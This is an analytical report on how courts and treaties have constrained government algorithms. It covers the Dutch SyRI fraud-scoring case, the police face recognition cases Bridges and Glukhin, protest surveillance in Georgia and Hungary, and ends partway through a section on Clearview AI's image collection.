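In February 2020 a Dutch court struck down the rules behind SyRI, a government system that combined personal records and flagged people for fraud investigations. The court based its ruling on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a human rights treaty ending a government's use of an algorithm. But by then SyRI had produced little and no agency was using it.

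### How SyRI flagged people

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "risk indication system") grew out of fraud teams that Dutch agencies set up together in 2003. In one early project, officials used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of welfare claimants in 65 municipalities. Parliament gave SyRI its own legal basis in 2014.

The law listed 17 categories of data that SyRI could use, including work, fines, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and whether someone had health insurance. In its judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that the system could not use.

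A risk report came about in four steps.

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to approve a project. They had to name the data and the risk model they wanted to use.
2. A foundation that handles benefits data for municipalities replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, linked the files and ran the model. Each warning sign earned a person points, with more points for rarer signs. Anyone whose total reached a fixed threshold became a potential hit.
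3. The foundation restored the identities of the potential hits and sent their data to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who decided which people were worth investigating.
4. The minister sent risk reports on those people to the participating agencies. Police and prosecutors could ask for them too.

The government gave only a few examples of warning signs, such as having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. A risk report was not proof of fraud, and an agency could not penalise someone on that basis alone. But the report could stay in a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person about it. People who knew about the register could ask whether they were in it.

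### What it is known to have found

Fraud teams used SyRI's forerunners in 21 projects completed between 2008 and 2014, nearly all of them in single neighbourhoods. *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (2015), a letter to parliament from the minister at the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, puts the proceeds at about €22 million in taxes, benefits and fines, more than half of it tax. The figures don't show how much the software contributed, because the letter gives no results for the 138 other projects that the teams ran without it.

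Agencies started only five projects under the 2014 law, two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. Practical or technical problems hindered the work, according to Computable's *Anti-fraudesysteem Syri schendt privacy* (2020).

More is known about Capelle, a town next to Rotterdam, because a Green Left member of parliament kept asking about it. The state secretary for social affairs reported in written answers that SyRI had produced 137 risk reports there, which led to a list of 41 addresses (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2018). Officials had since destroyed the data, as the law required, so nobody could reconstruct the whole procedure. A year later, the state secretary said the reports had played no part in the investigations because some data fields had been wrong (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2019). A draft report on the project gave a different reason. SyRI had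 mostly turned up facts that the agencies already knew or that were out of date. The final version left out the statement that SyRI had led to no investigations, and the ministry could not establish why. Two weeks after the judgment, the state secretary confirmed that, as far as anyone could trace, no investigation in Capelle had followed from a SyRI report (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2020).

The Capelle team did investigate 113 other files, which it had selected without SyRI, and found no violation in 62 of them.

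The same answers revealed a failure in SyRI's safeguards. The foundation was supposed to destroy the linked files within four weeks of passing on the potential hits. It destroyed the Capelle and Eindhoven files almost 18 months late, and the state secretary learned of the delay only after making enquiries.

### Who was able to sue

In March 2018 a coalition of civil society groups sued the Dutch state. The court accepted claims from four of them: the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, a civil rights platform, the campaign group Privacy First and an association of psychotherapy practices. The trade union federation FNV joined in support.

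Two well-known authors were also claimants, but the court rejected their claims because they could not show a concrete link between themselves and SyRI's data. Hardly anyone could have done so, since the agencies did not have to tell people that SyRI had processed their records. The case might not have gone ahead if the law had required an identifiable victim, but Dutch law lets an organisation sue on behalf of the interests it represents, and Privacy First represents everyone in the country.

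Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief. The American Society of International Law quotes its warning of "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society". The brief supported the claimants' argument that SyRI stigmatised poor neighbourhoods, and the judges took the risk of discrimination seriously. It is impossible to know whether they would have done so without the brief.

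### How the court applied Article 8

Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so they argued over whether the interference was justified. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim because it protects the country's economic well-being. It also found a pressing social need, citing government estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud.

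The claimants argued that SyRI could not be necessary because it had not worked. The judges rejected this because they found nothing in Strasbourg's case law that required a government to prove in advance that a tool works. They left open whether the law was clear enough for people to foresee how officials would use SyRI, following the Strasbourg court, which had not decided the same question in its 2008 judgment on British DNA records.

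SyRI failed on proportionality, mainly because of secrecy. The claimants described it as a dragnet that used deep learning, a technique in which software finds its own patterns in data. The government called it a "simple decision tree" but refused to disclose the model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it. It could not check the government's description, and this caused several problems:

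- People whom SyRI had flagged could hardly defend themselves without knowing how the model had reached its result.
- People whom it had not flagged could not find out whether the government had processed their data properly.
- Nobody outside the government could check for discrimination. Agencies had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that it would treat low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud.

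The government pointed out that analysts checked every potential hit. The court found this was not enough because how they made the final selection was also secret.

The judges also objected to the lack of independent review. Each agency decided whether its own data was necessary, but no outsider assessed the combined files before the minister approved a project. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The government had done one privacy assessment for the law as a whole and none for individual projects.

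The court found that SyRI's law provided no insight into the model and no other safeguards to make up for the secrecy. It did not rule that governments must publish their fraud models, so a secret model with strong independent review might have passed. It also refused to order the government to hand over the models or destroy all the data, and it did not decide whether SyRI broke the EU's rules on automated decisions.

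The court declared that Section 65 of the Dutch act on work and income agencies, which authorised SyRI, had no binding effect, and neither did the chapter of the accompanying decree that contained the detailed rules. Section 64, which lets the same agencies share data to fight fraud, stayed in force. The Capelle team had used that section to select the 113 files it investigated, whereas SyRI, as far as anyone could trace, had led to no investigations there.

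### Why a treaty could override the statute

Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution require courts to set aside a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision "binding on all persons". The University of Groningen's *The Hague Court Ruling of 14-09-2016* explains that this roughly means a provision giving people rights and duties. Article 8 of the ECHR qualifies. A British court, by contrast, can declare an act of Parliament incompatible with the ECHR but must still apply it.

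Dutch courts have used the same power to enforce the tobacco convention, a framework convention that has no court of its own. In October 2014 the Supreme Court relied on it to end an exemption that had let small cafés allow smoking. In September 2019 the court ruled that smoking rooms in cafés and restaurants also broke the convention, and the ban took effect immediately, according to the Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport's *Tabaksbeleid* (2019). A treaty with weak international enforcement can therefore have strong effects where national judges apply it directly.

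The AI convention is less suited to being relied on directly in court. The tobacco convention requires effective protection from smoke in indoor public places, and a judge can see that a smoky café does not provide it. A judge would find it harder to decide whether a government's measures on AI are "adequate" or "appropriate". The Netherlands will also be bound only through the EU, so the EU's court would ultimately decide whether people could rely on the AI convention directly.

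### Giving up a system that no one was using

The government did not appeal. In the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (2020), the state secretary told parliament that agencies could no longer use SyRI in its existing form. No projects were running, and no new requests had arrived for some time. The state secretary said one reason for not appealing was that SyRI had not proved its worth.

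The government therefore gave up little by complying, and the case is weak evidence that a court could as easily stop a system that officials valued. The ruling still mattered because the inspectorate had been developing new models for companies and addresses, and without the judgment the minister could have approved more projects in other cities.

The state secretary also wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards. In the meantime, risk-based checks and the joint fraud teams would continue.

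### Data sharing and risk scores since the ruling

In June 2024 the Netherlands adopted a broader data-sharing law, Staatsblad's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024). It took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships, whose work includes fighting organised crime and money laundering, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). Like SyRI, the law raises the question of what agencies may learn about people by combining their files, but it does not directly replace SyRI, which dealt mainly with benefits and tax.

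In May 2020, the SyRI claimants wrote to the cabinet about the bill, reminding ministers that the court had found SyRI's limits too loose and its safeguards ineffective (SyRI-coalitie, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2020). Computable reports that the data protection authority opposed several drafts, and that FNV feared a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Parliament passed a revised bill. With some exceptions, agencies must now notify people when they exchange their data, which SyRI's law did not require. A separate act, Staatsblad's *wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), gives parliament a say before the government adds other partnerships.

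SyRI was also never the only way to score people for fraud. FNV found that 158 municipalities had used a "fraud scorecard" for welfare applicants from 2004 onwards. Municipalities are increasingly using algorithms, according to Bagchi (2025), in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, published by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom.

The best recent evidence on national agencies comes from a 2025 study for a network of public service providers. The interior ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (June 2026) summarises it. The agencies in the study still used software to select files for checking. They reported that an employee always examined a file before making a decision, and that they did not store or share the risk selections. If they are right, this is a real improvement on SyRI, which kept risk reports for up to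 two years and made them available to the police.

Agencies had begun testing their tools for bias, but not yet systematically. They did not tell people in their decisions that software had helped select their files, though some were working on this. Some agencies may not have recognised all their risk-selection tools as such. The study was small and relied on agencies' own accounts, so its results may not hold for the whole government.

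The data protection authority advised in 2024 that such tools need no specific law if they only select files, an official then makes a meaningful decision, and the agency meets other conditions, including checks for discrimination. This could make them harder to challenge than SyRI, which was based on a published statute that the claimants could attack. Without such a statute, critics must first find out that a tool exists and how the agency uses it.

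The ruling ended SyRI, but agencies kept using other software to select people for checks. Some safeguards have since improved, though the childcare benefits scandal may have contributed to that as much as the ruling did.

### What the AI convention would have added

The AI convention might not have covered SyRI. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules people have written, and the government's "simple decision tree" could fall into that category. Because the model was secret, nobody outside the government could have checked. Article 8 of the ECHR applied whether or not SyRI counted as AI.

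If the convention had applied, several of its articles would have addressed the faults the court found.

| Missing from SyRI | Relevant duty in the AI convention | Limit of that duty |
|---|---|---|
| Insight into how the model worked | Document systems and give relevant information to those entitled to it (Article 14) | Governments may withhold information for reasons of public order |
| Notice to people with a risk report | Inform affected people where appropriate (Article 14) | An agency could argue that SyRI only prompted an investigation and did not inform a decision |
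| Assessment of each project | Assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life (Article 16) | Governments may limit detailed assessments to certain categories of system |
| Independent review | Have an independent oversight mechanism (Article 26) | It need not approve a system before use |

The Dutch judges had a good answer to the argument about investigations, holding that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no penalty followed. A court could read the AI convention the same way, but the convention does not require this.

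In the Netherlands, these duties would have added little to EU data protection law. The judges had already used that law's principles of transparency and data minimisation to decide what Article 8 required, and they could have used the AI convention in the same way. The convention's documentation duty might have been the most useful part. Officials had to destroy the personal data from Capelle, but they could have kept a record of the model, its tests and its error rates. A court or regulator could then have checked whether SyRI was a simple decision tree, and whether it worked.

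## Police face recognition in Britain, Russia, Georgia and Hungary

Police face recognition is a harder test of human rights law than SyRI was, because SyRI was unused, while police forces that have face recognition usually want to keep it. Live face recognition checks everyone who passes a camera against a watchlist within seconds, so officers can stop a person on the spot. Retrospective face recognition searches a database for someone in a picture that police already have, such as a frame from a protest video.

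Police in Britain, Russia and Georgia have used face recognition in public places, and Hungary passed a law allowing police to use it against people at banned marches. The four countries have different treaty obligations.

| Country | AI convention | European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Signed in 2024, not ratified | Bound |
| Russia | Not signed | Bound until 16 September 2022 |
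| Georgia | Signed in 2024, not ratified | Bound |
| Hungary | Not signed, but the EU has ratified | Bound, and also subject to the EU's AI Act |

### What was unlawful in South Wales

South Wales Police used live face recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, according to Doyle Clayton's *Court of Appeal* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed the cameras had scanned him twice, once while out before Christmas and once at a protest outside an arms fair. He sued the force and lost in the High Court in 2019. SCL's *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020) reports that his case was the first in any court to consider the technology.

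Bridges appealed on five grounds, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal agreed with him on three (Deka Chambers, *Judgment in Bridges*, 2020). Tomlinson's *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2020) explains what the force had done wrong.

1. Its use of the cameras was not "in accordance with law", the first test under Article 8 of the ECHR. The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.
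2. Its data protection impact assessment was inadequate. The force had wrongly assumed that it was not interfering with people's Article 8 rights.
3. It had not met its equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their work affects different groups. The force had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

The court found that the police had not done enough to check whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software was biased. It also rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The judges thought the effect on him was slight, and that it was no more serious because the cameras had scanned many other people. This is a questionable way to assess mass surveillance, because a system that affects each person only slightly could pass however many people it scans.

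The police could correct all three faults without giving up the cameras. South Wales Police did not appeal, but suspended live face recognition and rewrote its policies. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, issued national guidance on choosing watchlists and locations. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police also had the National Physical Laboratory test their software. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference in errors by sex or ethnicity at the setting the forces used, although Black people were more likely to trigger false alerts at lower settings.

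### Far more scanning after the ruling

British police now use live face recognition much more than they did before Bridges won his case. Nobody publishes a single national series, so these figures come from several sources. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates used police records to count deployments in 2023 and 2024, and the Met publishes an annual report. The Croydon figure, from a trial of fixed cameras in south London, is in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

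| Period | Police | Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 to April 2019 | South Wales | About 50 | | |
| 2023 | England and Wales | 63 | | |
| 2024 | England and Wales | At least 256 | Nearly 4.7 million | |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | Met | 203 | Over 3 million | 962 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | Met, Croydon trial | Fixed cameras | | 173 |

The rows overlap, and someone who walks past a camera twice counts as two faces. The Met made about one arrest for every 3,000 faces it scanned. It recorded ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to establish bias, but they are a good reason to keep testing.

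The Home Office also reports that crime in Croydon was 10.5 per cent lower than a year earlier. But the announcement gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the fall could have happened anyway. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. So police are also using watchlists to check on people who may have done nothing wrong since their conviction. The Bridges ruling required rules on who could be on a watchlist, but left the police and government largely free to decide how many people to include.

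The ruling also concerned only live face recognition. British police make far more retrospective searches, mainly of custody photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the software used for these searches. At one setting, the software falsely matched 5.5 per cent of Black people, 4 per cent of Asian people and 0.04 per cent of white people. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates found that police chiefs had raised the matching threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias, then reversed the change because forces were getting fewer leads. The Home Office says that a replacement without bias will be available from 2027. The equality duty applied to these searches, but without a court case it did not stop the police from using biased software.

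### A statute that is still only a plan

The British government began a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025 and responded on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the government intends to legislate for police and other public bodies, and to replace several existing overseers with one independent body.

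Under the plans, police could use live face recognition only where they believed wanted people might be present. They would have to follow a statutory code of practice, and independent testers would check the software for bias. In extreme cases, the new regulator could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Businesses such as shops would get a separate code.

EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that these rules would be introduced through the Police Reform Bill, and that the existing biometrics commissioner supports them but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards. The rules' effect depends largely on those details. The condition that "wanted people could be present" may not restrict police much, because it is true of almost any busy high street. The power to seek an injunction would be a larger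 change, because at present someone like Bridges has to find lawyers and sue.

The government is also spending £11 million to triple the number of live face recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales, although Parliament has not yet approved the new safeguards.

Human rights law has given British police a procedure for using face recognition without reducing how much they use it. The ruling probably delayed live scanning by a year or two and led to better testing. It may also have helped forces expand their use later, since they could answer critics by citing national guidance and a laboratory report. Cheaper, more accurate software and government money would have encouraged wider use even without the ruling.

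There is little reason to think the AI convention led to the British plans. The plans would help Britain meet the convention's articles on risk assessment and independent oversight, but the Home Office's stated reasons are the need for public confidence and the "patchwork" of existing rules. The Bridges case had exposed much of the problem with those rules four years before Britain signed the convention.

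### A man with a cardboard figure in the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protest. Police found pictures of this online. According to the Ukrainian Judiciary's account of the case, Glukhin said officers used the pictures and metro camera footage to identify him, then used live face recognition to find and arrest him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for not notifying the authorities of a one-man demonstration that used an object.

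Moscow equipped more than 3,000 cameras with live face recognition in September 2017 and extended it to the metro the following spring, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia*.

Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition on him, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The Strasbourg court accepted that they had used it because it saw no other explanation for how quickly they had identified him, the government had not denied it, and there were many reports of similar cases. In Lupu's account, treaties do little to prevent torture because victims lack the proof needed to hold governments responsible. The court did not let the state benefit from keeping no record, which is important for anyone challenging secret software.

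In July 2023 the court found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) applies the Article 8 tests:

- **Basis in law.** Police need detailed rules on when they may use face recognition, with strong safeguards against abuse, and live use requires even more. The judges doubted that Russia's broadly worded law met this standard but did not rest their decision on it.
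- **Legitimate aim.** The court was prepared to assume that the police were trying to prevent crime.
- **Necessity.** Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, and the offence was minor. Using such intrusive technology against him met no pressing social need, and could frighten other people out of protesting.

Cocito (2024) points out that the judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* calls face recognition highly intrusive but does not treat it as inherently incompatible with human rights. A government with detailed rules can still use it. But the ruling is stricter than *Bridges* in one respect. Russia would still have lost with better paperwork, because its police used the technology against someone whose conduct did not justify it.

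### A judgment that Russia would not carry out

The court could still hear the case because the events took place before Russia stopped being a party to the ECHR on 16 September 2022, six months after the Council of Europe expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine. Russia remained bound to carry out such judgments, but its parliament had passed a law in June 2022 under which Russian authorities would not enforce any of the court's judgments that became final after 15 March that year. The law covered the Glukhin judgment, which became final in October 2023.

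The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages, plus legal costs, but could not make Russia pay or change its policing. The Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022) reports that Russia had not fully carried out 2,129 earlier judgments and decisions when it left the Convention.

Moscow police kept using cameras against the opposition. In March 2024 the Russian monitoring group OVD-Info reported that police had used camera footage to identify and detain people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia's departure from the ECHR cannot fully explain this, since police arrested Glukhin while the convention still bound Russia.

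The judgment could matter more in other countries. It formally binds only Russia, but the Strasbourg court would apply the same reasoning to a similar complaint against any current member state, including Georgia.

### Cameras on Rustaveli Avenue

Georgia signed the AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Less than three months later, the government announced it was suspending its bid to open EU membership talks until 2028, and protesters began gathering every night outside parliament in Tbilisi. Beridze (2026) reports in *Wie russische Überwachungssoftware die georgische Zivilgesellschaft unterdrückt* that hundreds of people were still gathering each night after nearly 580 days, but that the government had broken the movement with physical force, face recognition software and a network of AI-supported cameras.

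In December 2024 Georgia's parliament increased the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari (about $1,800), more than two months' average pay, and banned face coverings at protests. In October 2025 it replaced the fine with up to 15 days' detention and made repeat offences punishable by up to a year in prison. Many protesters learned of their fines only afterwards; no officer had stopped them at the scene.

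Police would struggle to detain several hundred people every night, but they can film a crowd, identify people later and send out penalties. The ban on masks stops people from hiding their faces. A record of everyone who attended becomes far more threatening once a second offence can mean prison.

Georgia has face recognition technology and uses cameras to punish protesters. An investigation by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch found that the interior ministry had been buying a face recognition system called Polyface from the Moscow company Papillon since 2013 (Kokaia 2026, *AlgorithmWatch*). On 1 July 2026, Mamuka Mdinaradze, the minister who coordinates law enforcement, said the government would try to install face recognition "not only on Rustaveli Avenue and in central districts" but across the country, which he described as crime prevention and public security (Kokaia 2026, *Mdinaradze*).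 The plan is part of a wider security upgrade (Georgia Today 2026, *Georgia Plans Nationwide Facial Recognition Network and New Anti-Drone Defenses*).

It is less clear how often software identifies the protesters. Officers may recognise regular protesters themselves or find their names on social media, and Georgia publishes no count of cases that began with a face recognition match. The evidence that police use Polyface in particular to identify protesters is also weaker than the evidence that they bought it. The AI convention's duty to document systems and inform the people affected would help settle both questions, but the convention does not yet bind Georgia.

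### What Georgia owes as a signatory

Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Georgia has joined, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it ratifies or makes clear that it does not intend to. If it ratifies, a similar duty continues until the treaty takes effect, provided this is not unduly delayed.

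This is a much smaller obligation than following the treaty. Lawyers usually take Article 18 to forbid acts that would make it impossible or pointless to carry out the treaty later. If a treaty required a state to return a painting, for instance, the state could not burn it after signing. Georgia therefore does not yet have to assess the risks of its cameras, tell protesters that software identified them or set up an independent overseer.

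Georgia's use of face recognition probably does not breach its duty under Article 18, because the government could switch off the cameras or regulate them on the day the AI convention took effect. One could argue that it does, since the convention aims to keep AI consistent with democracy and a government that builds a national system for identifying its critics is working against that aim. But on that reading, almost any serious violation would breach Article 18, and signing would bind a state nearly as tightly as ratifying.

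Georgia's strict obligations come from the ECHR. *Glukhin* makes it very hard to defend using face recognition against peaceful protesters who have committed a minor offence, although a government could argue that blocking a main road every night is more disruptive than carrying a cardboard figure, as Glukhin did. The Strasbourg court still rules on Georgian protest cases. In June 2026 it found that Georgia had violated Zurab Karchava's rights by punishing him after he tried to pitch a tent in Batumi, according to *Strasbourg court rules Georgia violated rights in Batumi tent case* (Kokaia, 2026).

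There is also some resistance inside the state. The ombudsman, Levan Ioseliani, has asked the constitutional court to strike down criminal penalties for repeat protest offences, and he defended the challenge before parliament in June 2026 (Kokaia 2026, *Ombudsman*). If the court rejects it, protesters can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, but they may serve their whole sentences before it rules.

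Signing the AI convention did not cause any of this, and Georgia might have behaved the same way had it not signed. But signing has not visibly restrained the government, which gave up nothing by doing so and remained free to expand the cameras.

### Hungary's law against Pride marches

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed amendments that let police ban marches such as Budapest Pride, an annual demonstration for gay and transgender rights. The new rules relied on a 2021 child protection law that restricted showing homosexuality to minors. Anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and organisers could face a year in prison. The same amendments let police use face recognition to identify suspects in any petty offence. Until then, they could do so only for petty offences that carried a jail sentence.

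EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, an analysis by a network of European digital rights groups, explains how a search works.

1. The police send a still image, which could be a frame from their own video of a march, directly to the system of the state forensic institute.
2. The system converts the face into a numerical template and compares it with templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences.
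3. It returns codes for the five closest matches.
4. The police decide which of the five may be the suspect and request the photographs from the government's databases.

In the institute's standard procedure, two experts must independently agree on a match. The automatic version, used for petty offences, has no such check, so people accused of those offences get less protection against a mistake.

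### The argument over "real time"

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions for matters such as serious crime. Brando Benifei, who co-chairs the European Parliament group that monitors the Act, told Euronews (2025) that using biometric cameras to identify protesters was plainly illegal. He would be right if the Hungarian police identified people as they marched. If they ran the searches later, the Act would treat that use as high-risk and regulate it, but not ban it.

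EDRi argues that the Hungarian system counts as real time. Police can connect to it directly during a march, and the Act also covers short delays, so that governments cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the scene. On this view, an officer who films a marcher and gets a name during the march breaks the ban, even though the software handles only still images.

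EDRi inferred how the police would operate mainly from the text of the law and had to ask the police to confirm it, which weakens its argument. The ban would not apply if officers waited until the next day to search their footage. EDRi replies that the law itself is the problem because it does not rule out immediate searches.

Lawyers could also dispute whether the ban covers petty offences, since it refers to police work on "criminal offences". EDRi points out that EU judges consider an offence's nature and penalty as well as how a country classifies it, and that Hungary's data protection law treats handling petty offences as law enforcement. This argument is stronger than the one about timing, because if the ban excluded petty offences, the Act would protect a suspected robber from live face recognition but not a marcher.

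The AI Act's distinction between live and later searches does not fit protests well, because someone deciding whether to march will hardly care whether a fine would come the same day or two weeks later. The ECHR works better here, because the test in the Glukhin judgment is whether the police had good enough reason to identify a peaceful protester at all.

### The Commission's cautious response

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. But Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that the Commission said the plan's legality would depend on whether the searches were live or retrospective. Hungary's minister for EU affairs, János Bóka, denied that there was a Pride ban.

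Campaigners were still waiting six months later, when ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), published on 30 September, called on the Commission to start infringement proceedings, which can end in the EU's court. The Commission's caution was understandable, because it would have had to prove how Hungarian police used the system. But that caution meant the new ban did little for marchers in its first year.

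The Budapest Pride march went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban, after the mayor, Gergely Karácsony, had declared it a city event. *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene 2026) gives the organisers' estimate of 350,000 to 400,000 people. The following month, the police announced that they would not pursue participants. Fining so many people would have been politically dangerous, even with software to identify them all.

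Pécs, a smaller city, held its own march that autumn. The police banned it and Hungary's highest court upheld the ban, as EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* describes. Prosecutors charged the organiser in Pécs and the mayor of Budapest early in 2026.

### An election and a ruling nine days apart

Viktor Orbán's party lost the Hungarian election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. On 21 April the EU's court ruled that Hungary's 2021 child protection law violated EU law, including the EU's founding values. It was the first time the court had found a country in breach of those values (Wahl, 2026, *Hungary*). The Commission's case concerned the 2021 law and did not depend on the AI Act.

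Prosecutors dropped the charges against both organisers on 4 June. Czene reports that they did so because of the EU ruling. The police also allowed the 2026 Budapest march, although the ban was still in force, and gave no legal explanation. Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union suspected that the police had banned the 2025 march on political orders and allowed the next one because the government had changed. He warned that a future government could use the same provision again.

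The timing makes it very hard to separate the ruling's effect from the election's. The ruling gave prosecutors a legal reason to drop the cases, but they might have dropped them under the new government anyway. If Orbán had won, they might have ignored the ruling.

On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament voted by 139 to 51 to reform the child protection law (Bayer 2026, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*). The bill removes the provisions that targeted gay and transgender people, according to Lavers (2026, *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from ‘child protection’ law*). This should undermine the ban on Pride marches, because the ban refers to that law.

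Changing the child protection law would not repeal the face recognition power, which does not depend on that law and covers suspects in every kind of petty offence. Kárpáti reported in *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok* that the rules allowing biometric surveillance were still in force at the time of the June march. Human Rights Watch welcomed the government's reforms in September but said more was needed, in *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026).

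### Courts, elections and the price of defiance

No treaty has led police in any of the four countries to give up face recognition. Governments in Russia, Georgia and Hungary also used it, or were ready to use it, against people whose only offence was a minor breach of protest rules. These offences were hardly worth investigating by hand, but software makes it easier to identify each person, so a small fine can effectively deter a large crowd.

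The countries differ most in what happens after someone objects. Bridges won in a British court, and the police obeyed without any threat of sanctions. Glukhin lost in Russia's courts, won in Strasbourg nearly four years after his protest, and got nothing from his government. Hungary's highest court upheld a ban on a march, and the EU's court ruled against the law behind the ban only about five years after parliament had passed it. A national judge who can stop the police quickly helps a protester much more than a judgment that arrives years later.

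Political competition matters at least as much. Hungary's courts and government had been under Orbán's influence for 16 years, but voters could still remove him, and a large city could still defy him by holding the march. Georgian protesters have an ombudsman and access to the European Court of Human Rights, but Georgia has had no comparable change of government. In Britain, competition has not restrained the police much because face recognition is fairly popular. The Home Office reports strong public support for it, so a government may gain votes by expanding it, and few people are wrongly stopped because of it.

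The penalties for ignoring a ruling also vary, though severe ones do not guarantee obedience. Russia had already left the ECHR and had nothing further to lose in Strasbourg. Hungary faced much more serious penalties. In 2024 the EU's court ordered it to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for failing to follow an earlier judgment on asylum, and Orbán's government still refused to comply. The EU was also withholding billions of euros over rule-of-law problems, and according to Wahl, about €10.4 billion was still blocked in May 2026, when Magyar's new government promised to cooperate. The money gave Magyar a reason to move quickly, though it had not persuaded Orbán.

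## Clearview AI and the choice over private firms

When British and Hungarian police search for a face, they mostly use pictures the state already holds, such as custody photographs and passports. The American company Clearview AI offers police a much larger collection, which it built by copying photographs of faces from websites and social media. The AI convention would fully cover a police officer's search of that collection, unless the search was for national security. But the convention lets each government choose how to deal with the company's copying, which makes those searches possible.

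### How the service works

Clearview's system, as the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) describes it, works in four steps.

1. Automated programs visit public web pages and copy the photographs, along with details such as the page's address and any linked social media profile. Some websites carry instructions telling such programs to stay away. Clearview's own general program respects these if they exclude search engines, but its contractors' programs ignore them. None of the programs gets past a password.
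2. Software discards the images without faces, converts each remaining face into a list of numbers, and stores similar faces close together.
3. A police officer uploads a photograph, and the software compares that face with the stored ones.
4. The officer sees up to 120 similar faces, each with a green or amber circle to show how close the match is and a link to its source. The system does not say whether two pictures show the same person, so the officer has to decide.

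Clearview had about 20 billion images in October 2022. It now advertises more than 70 billion, according to Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*. The US Department of Homeland Security's own databases hold about 1.2 billion face images, as reported in Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Clearview's collection is nearly 60 times as large, though a government photograph is more likely to come with a confirmed name. Police had run about 2 million Clearview searches by mid-2024, twice the March 2023 total, according to the company's chief executive in Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*.

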